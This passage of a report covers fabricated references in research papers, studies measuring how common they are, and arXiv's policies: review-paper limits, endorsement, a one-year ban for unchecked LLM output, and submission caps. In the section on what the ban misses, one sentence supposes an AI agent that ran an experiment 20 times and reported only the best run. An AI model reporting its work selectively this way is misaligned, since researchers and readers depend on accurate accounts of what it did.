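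Other researchers have counted the papers that contain at least one fake reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300, half of them from the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill cite a study by Bienz and colleagues of four other computer-science conferences. Naddaf and Quill also worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that at least 65 cited a work that did not seem to exist. The Next Web (2026) reports on a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University.

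| Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one apparent fake | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Three language-processing conferences | 2.6% | Sakai and colleagues |
| Four other computer-science conferences | 2–6% | Bienz and colleagues |
| Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% | Naddaf and Quill |
| Biomedical papers | 0.2% | Topaz and colleagues |

The differences come partly from the methods. Naddaf and Quill's figure is a minimum, because they checked only 100 publications by hand. Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or similar identifier, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), so the team would have missed fakes without one. Bienz and colleagues included references with reworded titles, some of which may point to real papers.

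It is clearer that fabricated references are increasing than how common they are. Sakai's figure was about 0.3% in 2024. Topaz's team found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. It started with 464 suspicious references from across the field's literature and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated, so accusing anyone on the basis of an automated flag is risky.

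None of these studies gives a separate figure for AI safety papers or covers grant applications. The closest evidence comes from the big AI conferences where many safety researchers publish. GPTZero (2026), which sells detection tools, found over 100 hallucinated references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. It also screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 submissions contained a flagged reference. The organisers rejected those with confirmed fakes but did not tell Naddaf and Quill how many.

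Peer review often fails to remove fake references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints whose references included missing titles, and found that 85.3% of the fakes remained in the published journal versions. But Grounded AI flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion. Both findings can be true if editors reject the worst papers outright and seldom check references in the ones they accept.

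### More papers, and prose that tells readers less

Fake references are a visible part of a larger change in how many papers people write and how well readers can judge them by their writing. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, December 2025) analysed papers from three large preprint sites. It found that researchers who used LLMs produced more papers, and that complex language was becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's merit.

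Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites a *Forbes* report that submissions to one journal rose 42% after ChatGPT's launch and that the writing got worse.

Zhao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the *Science* study, looked at authors who cite nonexistent works. Before 2023, these authors had published 62.1% fewer papers than comparable authors on arXiv, but by 2025 they had largely caught up because their output had grown about twice as fast. This doesn't prove that LLMs caused the growth.

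The fabricated references are also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were missing rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period studied, while the share in which at least half were missing rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore look like ordinary research with one or two bad references, and a moderator who glances at the list will probably not notice them.

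### arXiv's first two restrictions

arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, but they do not peer-review it. On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer-science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and LLMs had made them easy to write because they need no new results. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules.

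The flattery study could still go straight onto arXiv because it reports an experiment, but a survey of research on flattery or a paper arguing that companies should test for it could not. Much writing on AI safety consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, so the rule affects this small field disproportionately.

According to Library Learning Space (2026), arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field on January 21, 2026, and Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. Previously, an email address from a recognised university or research institution was usually enough. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but arXiv does not expect them to check that the work is correct. The rule can keep out a stranger with a fabricated paper, but it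 does not prevent careless work by someone whose colleagues are willing to endorse them.

### The one-year ban

On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich (2026), chair of arXiv's computer-science section, announced on X a penalty for papers with unchecked LLM output. arXiv already held every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, no matter how they were produced. Dietterich wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

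His two kinds of example were hallucinated references and LLM comments to the author that nobody deleted, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary, or a note that the numbers in a table are illustrative and the author should replace them with real ones. The note about the table is much worse than a fake reference because it suggests that the reported results never came from an experiment.

Accounts by Dietterich, The Next Web and CERN Courier (2026) describe the process as follows:

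1. A detection program picks out a suspicious submission, or a reader files a complaint about a paper already on the site.
2. Moderators look for evidence in the text that the authors did not check it.
3. The chair of the relevant section confirms the case.
4. arXiv bans the authors from submitting for one year. They can appeal.
5. After the ban, they must get new papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them.

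arXiv has since described the last step less strictly. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier in July that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv requires peer review first "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. The requirement typically ends after three such papers.

The right of appeal matters because it can be hard to prove that a work does not exist. Of the 100 suspicious publications that Naddaf and Quill checked, 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. An author who cites such a journal should have the chance to produce the article.

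### What the ban catches and what it misses

The rule does not penalize honest use of AI. An agent could run the flattery study's experiment and draft every section without penalty, as long as the researchers reported this and checked the result. A moderator can show the author the fake reference or the undeleted comment, which anyone can verify, so arXiv does not have to prove that an LLM wrote the text, which a detector can only estimate.

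This standard is clear, but it catches only visible carelessness. A paper whose references are all real can still misrepresent them, and Zhao and colleagues consider that problem more common than invented titles and harder to detect. The ban also does not catch invented data in a neat table, or an agent that ran an experiment 20 times and reported only the best run.

The ban will probably catch a smaller share of unchecked papers as LLMs improve. Suppose an author pastes in 40 references from an LLM without looking at them, and each has the same probability *p* of being fake, independently of the others. The chance that the paper contains at least one is then

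1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰

If an AI model fabricates about 20% of references, as GPT-4o does, a paper with 40 unchecked references will almost certainly contain at least one fake. The chance falls to 33% if the model fabricates 1% of references, and to 4% if it fabricates 0.1%. The author is equally careless in all three cases, but at the 0.1% rate arXiv would usually find nothing.

Authors can also remove fabricated references without reading their papers. Free tools such as CheckIfExist look up every reference in scholarly databases, and an author could delete any that the tool cannot find. Removing fake references would still help, because they waste readers' time and can spread when other authors copy them. But a clean reference list would then be weak evidence that anyone had checked the rest of the paper.

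### Co-authors

arXiv generally holds all co-authors jointly responsible. In the sample disclosure for the flattery study, R.O. took responsibility for the code and figures and A.M. for the text. That division helps readers, but it would not protect R.O. from a ban if A.M. left in a fake reference. Co-authors therefore have a good reason to check each other's sections, though a junior researcher may find it awkward to check a supervisor's.

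One person who replied to Dietterich asked what would happen to someone listed as an author without their knowledge. Sigurðsson answered that joint responsibility applies only to those who agreed to be authors, and that secretly adding someone is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions involved. One researcher suggested that arXiv ask every co-author to confirm before a paper appears, which would prevent most such disputes.

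For scientific collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper. arXiv might also suspend that person, but it would not suspend everyone.

### Doubts about enforcement

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the ban's aim but doubts that arXiv can achieve it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), he points out that Zhao's estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year on arXiv, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors will have little reason to fear the ban. Before arXiv announced the ban, an estimated 78.8% of fake references in submissions got past the moderators.

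Selective enforcement could also be unfair. One person predicted in reply to Dietterich that arXiv would punish unknown researchers and spare famous ones. Dietterich accepted that both the AI detector and the moderators might be biased, and invited researchers to study this. His reply shows that arXiv uses the detector to decide which papers to examine, although The Next Web thought it could enforce the rule without one. If two authors each cite a fake paper, the one whose prose looks more like an LLM's is therefore more likely to be caught.

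Some researchers find a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin defends it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell authorship of manuscripts, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, told *Nature* that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to accept their work. In AI safety, banned researchers could reach much the same readers with a forum post.

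Journals have more varied penalties. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political-economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and does not allow them to be resubmitted. A graduated penalty is fairer to someone whose formatting tool corrupted one entry, but it requires investigating each case, and arXiv has very little time for that.

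It is unclear how often arXiv has used the ban. Sigurðsson did not give CERN Courier a total in July, and Gault (2026) did not include one in an October review of arXiv's measures for the news site 404 Media. Without the numbers of bans and successful appeals, outsiders cannot tell whether Richardson was right.

arXiv's next measure suggests that the ban had not solved its problem of volume. On October 1, it limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

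A limit is much easier to enforce than a ban because nobody has to prove that an author was careless, but it also applies to authors who check everything. At two papers a month, one person would need about 30 years to post the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in a day. A safety team whose agents produced sound results that quickly would have to combine them into fewer papers or publish them elsewhere. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably submit.
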